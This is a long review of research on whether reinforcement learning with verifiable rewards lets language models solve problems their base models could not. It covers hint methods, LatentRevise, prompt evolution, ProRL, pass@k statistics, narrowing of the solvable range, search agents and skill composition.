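Hints are also used to train large commercial models. According to *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), Baidu gave its model partial sketches of the reasoning on hard problems and shortened them as training went on. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) condenses a known solution into hints of several strengths and uses one only when every rollout in a trial group gets the same reward.

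### Does the gain survive without the hint?

Unaided scores on hard problems improved in both studies that compare them. Qu and colleagues report that a model trained with POPE solved about 10% more of the hard training problems than one trained the ordinary way, with 16 attempts per problem. On AIME 2025, POPE raised the base model's pass@1 from 48% to as much as 58%, and its pass@16 from 77% to as much as 83%.

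Zhu and Han use a stricter test, holding 22 problems out of training that the base model had failed 64 times each. All figures below are pass@1 on these problems without hints, from eight fresh attempts at each.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Equal mixture of five hint lengths | 25.6% | 19.3% |
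| AdaBack | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Monotone Frontier Curriculum | 31.8% | 23.3% |

The skills learned with hints clearly carry over to problems without them, but ordinary GRPO, which used no hints, produced most of the same gain. For the larger model, the best hint method gave 56 correct answers out of 176, compared with 42 for ordinary GRPO. Those answers cover only 22 problems, so two or three problems could account for the difference. The hint methods trained on far fewer problems than ordinary GRPO, but they needed a strong teacher and just as many training steps.

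With ordinary GRPO, the share of the 147 training problems that the model could solve within eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 400 and then levelled off. More than three-quarters were still unsolved at step 1,200. Zhu and Han also report that their method raised pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256, so it helped even when the model had many attempts.

Whether success with a hint will carry over depends on how much the model relied on it. Compare "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that writes out the factors. The first suggests something the model might have tried anyway, while the second does the step for it. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this as hint reliance. For a rollout y, it is

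ρ(y) = log π(y | problem and hint) − log π(y | problem alone)

Let ρ be the average over correct rollouts with the hint, and p_hint the success rate with the hint. They prove that the success rate without it satisfies

p ≥ p_hint × exp(−ρ)

If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and ρ is 2, it must already succeed at least 6.8% of the time without one. Xia and colleagues' system, HiLL, trains a second model to write hints that produce a mixture of passes and failures with low reliance. The second model sees the correct solution and one failed attempt. They report that HiLL beats both ordinary GRPO and earlier hint methods on a range of benchmarks.

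The inequality describes the model before it learns anything from the hint, which limits its use for problems that start at zero. A model that solves a problem 6.8% of the time will still fail eight times in a row more than half the time, so a system that gives hints after eight failures will often help with problems the model can already solve. If the true success rate is one in a million and the hint raises it to one in two, ρ must be at least 13, and the guarantee is useless. HiLL divides ρ by the length of the rollout, which lets it use hints on nearly impossible problems, but the guarantee no longer applies to the result.

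The source of a hint matters as much as the final score when judging how much a model explored on its own. When a person supplies the opening of a solution, that person has done part of the search. The model still has to find a way to finish and then learn to write the opening itself. If it later solves unfamiliar problems without help, the range of problems it can solve has expanded, but a supplied opening made that possible.

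### Repairing failed attempts

Most training sets for mathematics list only final answers. Ordinary RLVR uses the answer to grade the model's work, but the answer can also help construct a solution. Whenever the model got a problem wrong, *STaR* (2022), a forerunner of today's methods, gave it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there, then trained the model on that reasoning. The method still needed a model that could solve some problems on its own, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, could not get started even on arithmetic.

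Guo and colleagues' method, LatentRevise, repairs the model's own failed attempts. It takes the first 80% of a failed rollout and adjusts the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, without changing the model itself. It does this in ten small steps meant to make the known answer more likely, make the original wrong ending less likely, and keep the text close to normal language. The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted beginning. If the new answer is right, the system converts the beginning back into ordinary tokens and adds the repaired rollout to the group.

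This produced at least one correct rollout for about 40% of the problems that the smaller of their two models had failed 32 times. The next table shows the results of training only on such problems, with scores averaged over four ordinary mathematics benchmarks.

| Training on unsolved problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@32 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
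| None (starting model) | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

LatentRevise did better than doubling the group size and took less time. But its lead at pass@1 is small, and two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each. These scores also don't show whether the models learned to solve the training problems they had failed.

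The answer key provided most of the useful guidance. When Guo and colleagues removed the training objective that uses it, the small model's pass@32 fell to 39.6%, well below where it started. But access to the answer was not enough by itself. Another method showed the model the answer and then trained it to match the predictions it made with the answer visible, which lowered pass@1 to 7.1%.

A repaired rollout can contain a solution that the base model would almost never have written, so LatentRevise goes beyond ordinary sampling in this respect. But the search works backwards from a known answer, and the checker tests only the final result, so the method could reward reasoning that reaches the right answer without justifying it. Guo and colleagues give an encouraging example in which the repaired text corrects a misinterpreted condition, but one example can't show how common sound repairs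 are.

### Rewriting the prompt

Changing the prompt can also produce the first success. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating the model and rewriting its instructions. After every six training steps, GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, reads some of the rollouts, works out what went wrong and proposes new prompts. The system keeps several prompts that work well on different problems and divides each group of rollouts among them.

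They tested this on star graphs larger than those of Prakash and Buvanesh, with 25 branches of 20 points each. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 50 graphs in 16 attempts at each. With evolving prompts, it began to earn rewards at around step 50. The model solved only a few graphs with the first prompts, but GRPO-style training could reinforce those successes. Without prompt evolution, the reward stayed near zero until about step 250, then rose too.

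Prompt evolution therefore made learning start sooner, but it wasn't necessary. The 800 failures before training are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, the unchanged model would produce around 240 correct answers in 250 steps. Prompt evolution still used fewer rollouts overall, with roughly 21,000 for 50 steps and the attempts used to test prompts, compared with 64,000 for 250 ordinary steps.

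The model also had help beyond its pass/fail reward. Feedback showed where a proposed path went wrong, and even the first prompt, which ordinary training also used, contained most of the strategy for solving the puzzle. It included an instruction to check which of the starting point's neighbours leads to the destination before committing to a branch. This may help explain why ordinary training eventually worked here but not in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, although the models also differed.

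A model trained with an evolved prompt may come to depend on it, as it may with a hint. The star-graph rewards came from rollouts that used the evolved prompts. On HoVer-hard, a fact-checking task, Tiwari and colleagues found that the trained model scored 21.2% with its evolved prompt and 11.6% with the original one, so nearly half of its score depended on the evolved prompt.

### How much did someone supply?

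The table puts the methods in rough order, from the least knowledge of the solution supplied to the most.

| Method | What someone supplied | Failed attempts per problem before training |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit (Sun and colleagues) | A score for partly correct programs | 128 |
| Easier puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | A related kind of puzzle | 128 |
| LatentRevise (Guo and colleagues) | The final answer | 32 |
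| Prompt evolution (Tiwari and colleagues) | Advice based on failed attempts | 16 |
| POPE (Qu and colleagues) | The opening of a solution | 128 |
| Monotone Frontier Curriculum (Zhu and Han) | A solution, withdrawn step by step | 64 |
| Curriculum with teacher solutions (*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*) | Full solutions to a few dozen problems per round | 256 |

Distillation belongs at the far end, since it supplies full solutions throughout. The order is only approximate, because the amount of text doesn't reliably indicate how much it reveals. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model progressively longer parts of written solutions, and for 68–75% of the problems a longer part did not reliably help more than a shorter one. The steps that mattered most tended to come early. One sentence that names the right method can help more than a page of algebra, and an easier puzzle can reveal the method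 without any text about the solution.

The strongest evidence for exploration is at the top of the table, although partial credit worked on HAS and failed on PREPEND. Partial credit suits programs because tests are easy to run, but a final answer in mathematics is usually either right or wrong. Sun and colleagues suggest using proof checkers or step-by-step marking for mathematics, which would require a marker that can detect progress toward a solution.

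These differences matter most for problems that nobody has solved. A trainer has no worked solution to reveal and often no final answer, so most of the lower half of the table can't be applied to the problem itself. Partial scores and easier versions of the problem may still be available. The trainer could also use hints on solved problems and hope that the skills carry over, as they did to the 22 problems Zhu and Han held out.

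## Does ordinary training reach problems the base model could not solve?

Ordinary training, without hints or a specially built curriculum, enables a model to solve some problems that the base model failed in hundreds or thousands of attempts. The gains are clearest on puzzles. In mathematics they are small and hard to distinguish from luck, and the trained model usually loses more problems than it gains.

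### Thousands of steps

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve comes from ProRL, a paper NVIDIA published in May 2025. It argues that earlier experiments stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop. It reports tasks that the starting model never solved and the trained model always did.

NVIDIA's follow-up, *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), describes the recipe for ProRL's second version. The model trained for 3,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and the puzzles in Reasoning Gym. The system reset the KL penalty's reference point from time to time so that the model could keep moving away from where it started.

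ProRL's successes, like those on the dice puzzles, look less new when the starting model gets more attempts. The table shows Wu and colleagues' scores for one attempt and for many attempts.

| Puzzle | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Starting model, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs, standard | 14.0% | 100% | 100% with 64 |
| Colouring graphs with 15 points | 10.0% | 100% | 100% with 512 |
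| Colouring graphs with 20 points | 0.0% | 88.1% | 90.1% with 4,096 |
| ARC 1D | 1.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% with 2,048 |
| Boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 34.5% with 16,384 |

The 20-point graphs come closest to a jump from no success to complete success. If all of these puzzles were equally hard, the starting model's 90.1% would imply a success rate of about 0.06% per attempt, and ProRL would have raised that rate more than a thousandfold. Such an increase matters in practice, whether or not it counts as discovering new solutions. Reasoning Gym can generate graphs of many sizes, so smaller ones may have prepared the model for larger ones, as they did in the star-graph experiment.

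There was little sign of expansion in competition mathematics. On MATH-Beyond, ProRL's second version gained 11 problems and lost 38.

A common objection to ProRL is that it started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from solutions written by R1, rather than from a plain pretrained model. Some of the methods that ProRL made reliable may therefore have come from R1, and the distilled model may have used them only rarely. This weakens the claim that reinforcement learning found the methods by itself, but it doesn't affect the count of newly solved puzzles.

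### More rollouts instead of more steps

Liu and colleagues report that even ProRL's mathematics score levelled off at 3,000 steps and then fell with further training. When they restarted from step 3,000 with 512 rollouts per problem instead of 16, the score began to rise again. They conclude that some apparent limits of RLVR come from using too few rollouts.

Their theory describes how one update changes the total probability of all the correct tokens at a single token choice. Rewarding the sampled correct tokens and penalizing the sampled wrong ones both raise this total. Unsampled tokens can push it either way, because raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others, including correct ones. With more rollouts, fewer tokens go unsampled, so this unpredictable effect shrinks.

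In a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, training with small groups of samples sometimes made individual correct tokens less likely. With very large groups, this did not happen. However, correct tokens started with at least about 8% of the total probability, so the simulation does not represent a problem that the model almost never solves.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain a rare success. If p is 0.1%, a group of 512 has a 40% chance of containing at least one, though for a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups mean the model trains on fewer problems. The recovery that Liu and colleagues report is in benchmark scores, which sharpening can also raise, so we can't tell from it whether the larger groups made new problems solvable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a later recipe for science and mathematics, uses both ideas, with a long training phase followed by one with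 larger groups.

### Gains and losses in the same run

The overtraining study by Chen and colleagues gives the most detailed record of which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, with eight rollouts per problem. They tested it on 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, with 256 attempts at each. The base model had solved 711 of these and failed 265.

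After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265. At epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and had lost 152 of the 711. The next table sorts the problems gained and lost at epoch 20 by number of correct answers. For gained problems, this is the trained model's count in 256 attempts, and for lost problems, it is the base model's.

| Correct answers out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
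| At least one | 38 | 152 |
| At least two | 17 | 91 |
| At least five | 3 | 32 |

Losses outnumber gains by far too much for luck to explain.

The gains are less certain. Chen and colleagues point out that 27 of the 70 problems solved at epoch 2 had at least two correct answers, and that 68 of the 265 were solvable in at least two consecutive tests of the six they ran during training. A single lucky answer is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the base model may already have been able to solve these problems on rare attempts. An unchanged model would have two or more correct answers on about half of its "newly solved" problems if its success rates on such problems were spread evenly between zero and a few percent.

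Sampling the base model a second time would show how many of the 70 come from the selection effect. In the AIME experiment by Xu and colleagues, an untrained model solved 17.6% of the problems it had missed earlier, compared with 26.4% here at epoch 2. The comparison is rough because the models, tests and numbers of attempts differ, but it suggests that much of the early gain could be luck and some may be real.

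One run can both gain and lose problems because pass@256 is very sensitive to small changes in rare success rates and almost insensitive to changes in common ones:

| Success rate p | Pass@256 | Increase in pass@256 if p rises by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22.6 points |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 17.5 points |
| 1% | 92.4% | 1.7 points |
| 5% | over 99.9% | almost none |
| 12.5% | 100% | almost none |

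An update that raises the model's success rate on one hard problem from 0.1% to 1% may lower its rate on another from 1% to 0.1%. The first problem then usually counts as solved and the second as unsolved, though neither change would noticeably affect average accuracy. The base model also already solved far more problems than it failed, so training could lose more problems than it could gain.

Chen and colleagues call an update overtraining if it can no longer improve the measure of interest. By the end of their run, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight rollouts, up from 16% at the start. Further training on these problems could hardly raise pass@256, but it kept changing parameters that other problems depend on. Over the last 15 of 20 epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the range of problems the model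 could solve narrowed considerably, with pass@256 falling from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then overstate the case by arguing that even one success in eight rollouts means pass@256 on that problem has no room to improve. A problem that the model solves on 0.1% of attempts will occasionally produce a success in a group of eight, but its pass@256 is still only 23%. A model needs these lucky first successes to learn a nearly impossible problem.

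### Training only on failures

To separate useful updates from overtraining, Chen and colleagues trained another version that updated only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the two harder benchmarks they tested. Versions that updated only on problems with more successes did worse as the number of successes increased.

Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing in this experiment, because when every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the group's average, so each update made the model's wrong answers less likely. Each update left out problems with a correct rollout, so the run never reinforced a correct answer and can't have worked by finding rare solutions and repeating them. Making common wrong answers less likely may instead have made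 the model's attempts more varied, giving rare correct answers a better chance.

Eight failed attempts are also weak evidence that the base model could not solve a problem, so much of the improvement could come from problems it could already solve occasionally.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It gives the most weight to problems with no successes in eight rollouts, less to those with one, two or three, and none to the rest. The table compares its pass@256 with that of ordinary REINFORCE training.

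| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks without the usual narrowing. But its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three of them, and on the fourth, AIME 2025, it solved only three more problems than the base model, in a single run. The method seems to preserve the base model's abilities more than it expands them.

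### Why rare successes disappear

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorts problems by the base model's success rate and predicts that most losses will be "boundary" problems, with rates between about 0.2% and 10%. The model can solve these given many attempts, but often fails all eight attempts in a group.

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, training doesn't reward any of them, so the failures do no direct harm. But updates on other problems make the model more confident in its usual approaches. If the model rarely solves a problem at the edge of its ability, nothing counteracts this drift, and the rare solution may become too unlikely to appear again. Problems that the model usually solves are safe because each success reinforces the solution.

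Zhou tested a remedy called Per-Problem Base Anchoring. The base model first attempts each training problem eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, GRPO trains on the problem normally. If all eight fail, a KL penalty keeps the model's answers to that problem close to the base model's. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on the Omni-MATH test, and those for the trained models are averaged over three training runs.

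| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |

Zhou's method is almost the opposite of the failure-only run. Chen and colleagues updated only on problems with no successes, while Zhou kept GRPO away from them. Both methods protect against drift, Chen's by removing the updates that cause it and Zhou's by keeping the model's behavior on vulnerable problems from changing. Simpler measures also helped Zhou a little. Leaving those problems out of training entirely gave a pass@256 of 70.5%, and stopping at step 300 gave 70.2%.

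Zhou's figures should be read with some caution. One table reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems, while another reports an average loss of 201 across all problems. They can't both be true of the same 3,000 problems. The base model's pass@1 and pass@256 on two benchmarks also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal. If Zhou took them from that paper, differences in setup could account for part of the anchored model's 4-point lead over the base model. The comparison between the two trained versions is more reliable because they shared a setup and the anchored model did better in all three runs. Zhou does not claim that the method discovers new solutions.

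### Does narrowing come first?

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two sides of the debate are describing different stages of training. At first, the model's range of approaches narrows as it repeats successful ones it already favours. If training lasts long enough, it then begins to reinforce better approaches that the model had rarely tried.

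The argument starts from the logit, the raw score that the software converts into a token's probability. For a token v with probability π(v) and advantage A(v), the expected change in its logit is

η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all other tokens u. Because π(v) multiplies everything, a rare token hardly moves even if it is very good. The factor 1 − π(v) shrinks as a token becomes common, which slows the growth of whichever token is ahead.

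Yao and colleagues simulate a model with three choices: a common one that earns some reward, a rare one that earns more, and one that earns nothing. At first the common choice becomes more likely, the one that earns nothing becomes less likely, and the rare one stays about as likely as before. Once the choice that earns nothing has almost disappeared, the common choice earns less than the group average whenever the rare one appears in the same group, so the rare choice starts to become more likely.

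This second stage depends on the rare choice earning a higher reward. In RLVR, every correct answer normally earns the same reward, so if two methods both solve a problem every time, training doesn't favor the rarer one. The theory fits better when the rarer method is more accurate, for example when it gives the right answer 90% of the time and the common one 60%. Learning the rarer method would make the model more reliable on a problem it can already solve. It could help the model solve new problems only if the method also worked on other problems.

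The experiments test whether a variant called GRPO-N can keep training from narrowing the model. GRPO-N updates only on below-average answers, so it never directly reinforces the good ones. The starting model is again Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.6% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 22.6% | 73.3% | 9.2% | 46.7% |
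| GRPO-N | 23.6% | 73.3% | 9.5% | 66.7% |

GRPO-N's 20-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to six problems. Its score was 52.5% at 128 attempts and rose so steeply by 256 that at least eight of the 20 problems it solved must have had only a few correct answers. Its token choices also became more varied than the base model's, which could produce more lucky guesses on a test with whole-number answers. The result is promising, but it needs a fresh sample and a check of the reasoning.

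In runs that researchers have followed over time, gains have mostly come before losses, the reverse of what Yao and colleagues predict. Chen and colleagues found the most newly solved problems early in training, and losses accumulated later. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 on MATH-500 rose slightly by step 150 and then fell below the base model's. These runs may have been too short to reach a second stage of gains. ProRL is a better test of long training. Wu and colleagues found that its later version gained 48 problems, compared with 36 for the earlier version, but losses also rose, from 163 to 175.

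### Search agents

In the tests so far, the model wrote its whole answer without outside information. An agent can use tools and react to the results, which may give training more room to improve it. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a simple search tool. They measured pass@(k, T), the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with up to T rounds of search per attempt.

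They used three kinds of problem, with 100 test problems of each kind:

- **Mathematics.** These problems came from MATH-500, and the model could not search.
- **Comparison questions.** The model needs facts about two things that the question names, so it can look them up separately.
- **Bridge questions.** The first search has to supply the subject of the second. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to find out who directed it.

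One copy of the model was trained with GRPO on 200 comparison and bridge questions, and another on written example searches for the same questions. The table shows how many problems each copy could solve that the starting model could not, and how many it could no longer solve, with 64 attempts and up to five search rounds on the search questions.

| | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost |
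|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Comparison questions | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Bridge questions | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do on tasks where it has to gather information in sequence. On bridge questions, the GRPO model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but better with 64 attempts (81% against 77%). Sharpening normally produces the opposite pattern, where the trained model does better with one attempt and worse with many.

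These counts are small, however. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A split at least as uneven as the ten gains and two losses on both kinds of search question combined would occur about 4% of the time. At step 850 of the 1,000-step run, the GRPO model led the starting model by only one question of each kind. But it led on bridge questions at every limit on search rounds, by two to six questions, and Zhai and colleagues drew separate samples for each limit.

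The starting model may also have been at a disadvantage on comparison questions. It solved 84 of them with one search round but only 82 with five, so the extra rounds seem to have hurt its performance. The GRPO model's lead shrinks from four questions to two when compared with the starting model's one-round result.

On all five bridge questions that only the GRPO model solved, the starting model found the first fact but did not use it properly in the next search. It rephrased the original question, made the new query too specific, or picked the wrong name. The GRPO model more often copied the right name directly into its reasoning. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a shift of probability toward strategies the starting model already had. Since 64 failures in 64 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, the starting model might solve some of these questions with more attempts.

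The supervised results contrast with those in mathematics, where training on written solutions gained more problems than it lost. Here the example searches followed a fixed pattern, and the model learned to imitate it closely. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the supervised model used 15 different search sequences on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the GRPO model. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both copies trained on the same questions. But the GRPO copy also trained on about 16,000 of its own rollouts, while the supervised copy had 200 examples.

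Training on search left the range of mathematics problems the model could solve about the same. Neither copy of the model was trained on mathematics, so this result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning expands a model's range by different amounts in agent tasks and in mathematics.

### A trillion parameters

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A much larger model may be capable of many more methods that it rarely uses, so training could have more to bring out. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained one-trillion-parameter model that had no supervised training on reasoning. After 3,600 steps, the model solved 89.1% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt. A 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps of the same training.

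Those scores show that the larger model learned faster and reached higher accuracy, but not whether it learned to solve new problems. To find out, Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 early in training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase "discovery" and the second "sharpening".

A rise in pass@1024 counts as expansion within 1,024 attempts, but a curve of overall scores can't show which problems the model gained or lost, or whether it solved them in a new way. During early training, the model also learned to finish its answers in the required format, and the limit on their length was gradually raised from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Either change could make a problem solvable without a new method. The later plateau is also hard to interpret on a standard test. MATH-Beyond showed that much smaller base models solve nearly all of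 AIME 2024 in 1,024 attempts, so a trillion-parameter model could level off because few unsolved problems remain.

Tang and colleagues use "discovery" in a more limited sense than the word suggests. They write that early training brings out abilities that were dormant after pretraining, and they call the model's pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The experiment doesn't establish such a bound, which would require showing that no amount or kind of training could exceed it. The early rise does match what Chen and colleagues found, which is that most newly solved problems appeared near the start of training.

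The most impressive results come from models that outsiders can't test in this way. In 2026, models from AI laboratories solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May, for example, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nobody had solved this problem before, so the model can't have memorized the solution.

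Such results show what the whole system can do, but not how much reinforcement learning contributed. Better pretraining, supervised training and more computation per problem could also have helped. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a laboratory would need to publish the model's attempts at the same problems from just before that stage, made with the same tools and comparable computation. If the model failed before reinforcement learning and succeeded after it, the difference would count as expansion within the number of attempts tested.

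## Are newly solved problems solved by new skills?

Some newly solved problems are solved by new skills, at least in puzzles where researchers control what the model knew beforehand. There, models trained only by reward learned to combine steps they had been taught one at a time, and sometimes wrote shortcuts nobody had shown them. In competition mathematics, most of the measured gain comes from a small share of the choices a model makes within each answer, and it is less clear whether those choices amount to a new skill.

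Suppose a model starts to solve word problems that need two simultaneous equations. It may have learned a new procedure for solving such equations. It may already have been able to set up the equations and to solve them, but never did both in one answer. Or it may already have been able to do the whole problem, but usually started by guessing numbers. Pass@k can rise in all three cases, so researchers can't use it alone to distinguish them. They have to control what the model learned before reinforcement learning, check every step of its answers, or move pieces of the trained model's answers into the base model's.

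### Teaching the parts first

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught 25 functions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changes a string of letters, for example by reversing it or removing repeated adjacent letters, and has a name like func_16 that gives no clue to what it does. In the first stage, the researchers showed the model each function's code and collected its correct worked answers. They then fine-tuned the model on those answers without the code in the prompts, so that it had to remember what each function does.

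In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and received a pass/fail reward. Some runs used single functions, and others used pairs, such as removing repeated letters from "tiheass" and reversing the result to get "saehit". The test used combinations of functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
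|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 5% or less | about 1% |
| Reward, single functions only | under 25% | near zero | near zero |
| Reward, pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | — |

Reward training on pairs of functions carried over to longer chains, but reward training on single functions did not, even though it brought accuracy on single functions to about 90%. Fine-tuning only on successful attempts at the same pairs did much worse.

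Yuan and colleagues also compared the models over many attempts. On chains of five functions, a model trained on single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. On one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased. A lead that grows with more attempts is consistent with training having expanded what the model can do, but it can also appear when training makes very rare successes slightly more common.

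The models' mistakes are more informative. On chains of three functions, more than half of the starting model's answers ignored the nesting and worked out only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reward training on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common failure was a mistake inside a single function. (Gemini 2.5 Pro, not a person, sorted the mistakes.)

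The skill also transferred to Countdown, the puzzle of reaching a target by combining given numbers. A model first learned the basics of both tasks, then received reward training on strings only. Its accuracy on Countdown problems with three numbers was about 17% before the reward training, 20% after training on single string functions, and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. Another model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely on the puzzle.

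Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, object that Llama had already been pretrained on vast amounts of text, so the reward may have strengthened an existing habit of combining steps. The first stage may also have weakened that habit, since it used about 116,000 examples with one function each. If so, part of the later gain could be recovery. Testing the original Llama on nested functions with their code visible would show how well it could combine them before either stage.

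### When the parts stay separate

Other experiments confirm that practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but improved much less on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same with operations on data structures. Training on the combined tasks worked better, and mostly preserved or improved performance on the single operations. According to Yuan and colleagues, such failures occur because a model that practises only single steps never earns a reward for combining them.

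Practice on combined problems also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after ordinary RLVR and 69.4% after training that included chains of two. A model that solves two chains in five can already combine problems, so the gain looks like greater reliability.

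In at least one experiment, rewarding a model for combining skills was not enough to teach it to do so. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used supervised examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar arithmetic with 11 relabelled numbers, then trained it with GRPO on problems with three to five linked parts. The model improved substantially when the supervised examples had included two-part problems, but not at all when they hadn't, even though it could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with the string experiment.

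The starting difficulty may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, while this model started with combinations of three or more parts. Many of the rewards may also have gone to lucky guesses, since a guess among the 11 possible answers is right about 9% of the time. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports the explanation based on starting difficulty. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone never reached 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on combinations produced most of the improvement, bringing accuracy to between 40% and 48%, depending on the set of functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%.

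Longer chains also require longer answers, so success on them could reflect a better ability to sustain long answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) separated the effect of length from that of structure by drawing each Countdown solution as a tree. The expression (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) splits into two equal halves, while 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)) has most of its operations on the right. What the model learned through reinforcement learning carried over to problems with more numbers and to tree shapes it had not practised. But it learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones, even compared with other trees of the same depth, which length alone would not explain.

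### Controlling what pretraining contained

The objection that Llama's pretraining data is unknown doesn't apply if researchers create all of the pretraining data themselves. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this with models of 100 million parameters in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems in settings such as zoos and schools, with the number of operations setting the difficulty. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

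The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of different lengths. Whichever lengths they trained on, pass@1 rose on problems of two to ten operations but pass@128 did not, a pattern called sharpening. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost never succeeded. The largest gain was 42 points. They conclude that reward training extends a model's abilities only if pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems sit at the "edge of competence", where the base model fails most but not all attempts.

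This could explain why researchers who test on familiar mathematics problems find little expansion, while those who invent puzzles find more. But problems at the edge are by definition ones the model already solves occasionally, so the gains on problems with 11 to 14 operations may partly be very strong sharpening. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are better evidence of new combinations, because those problems were harder than anything in pretraining or in that training run.

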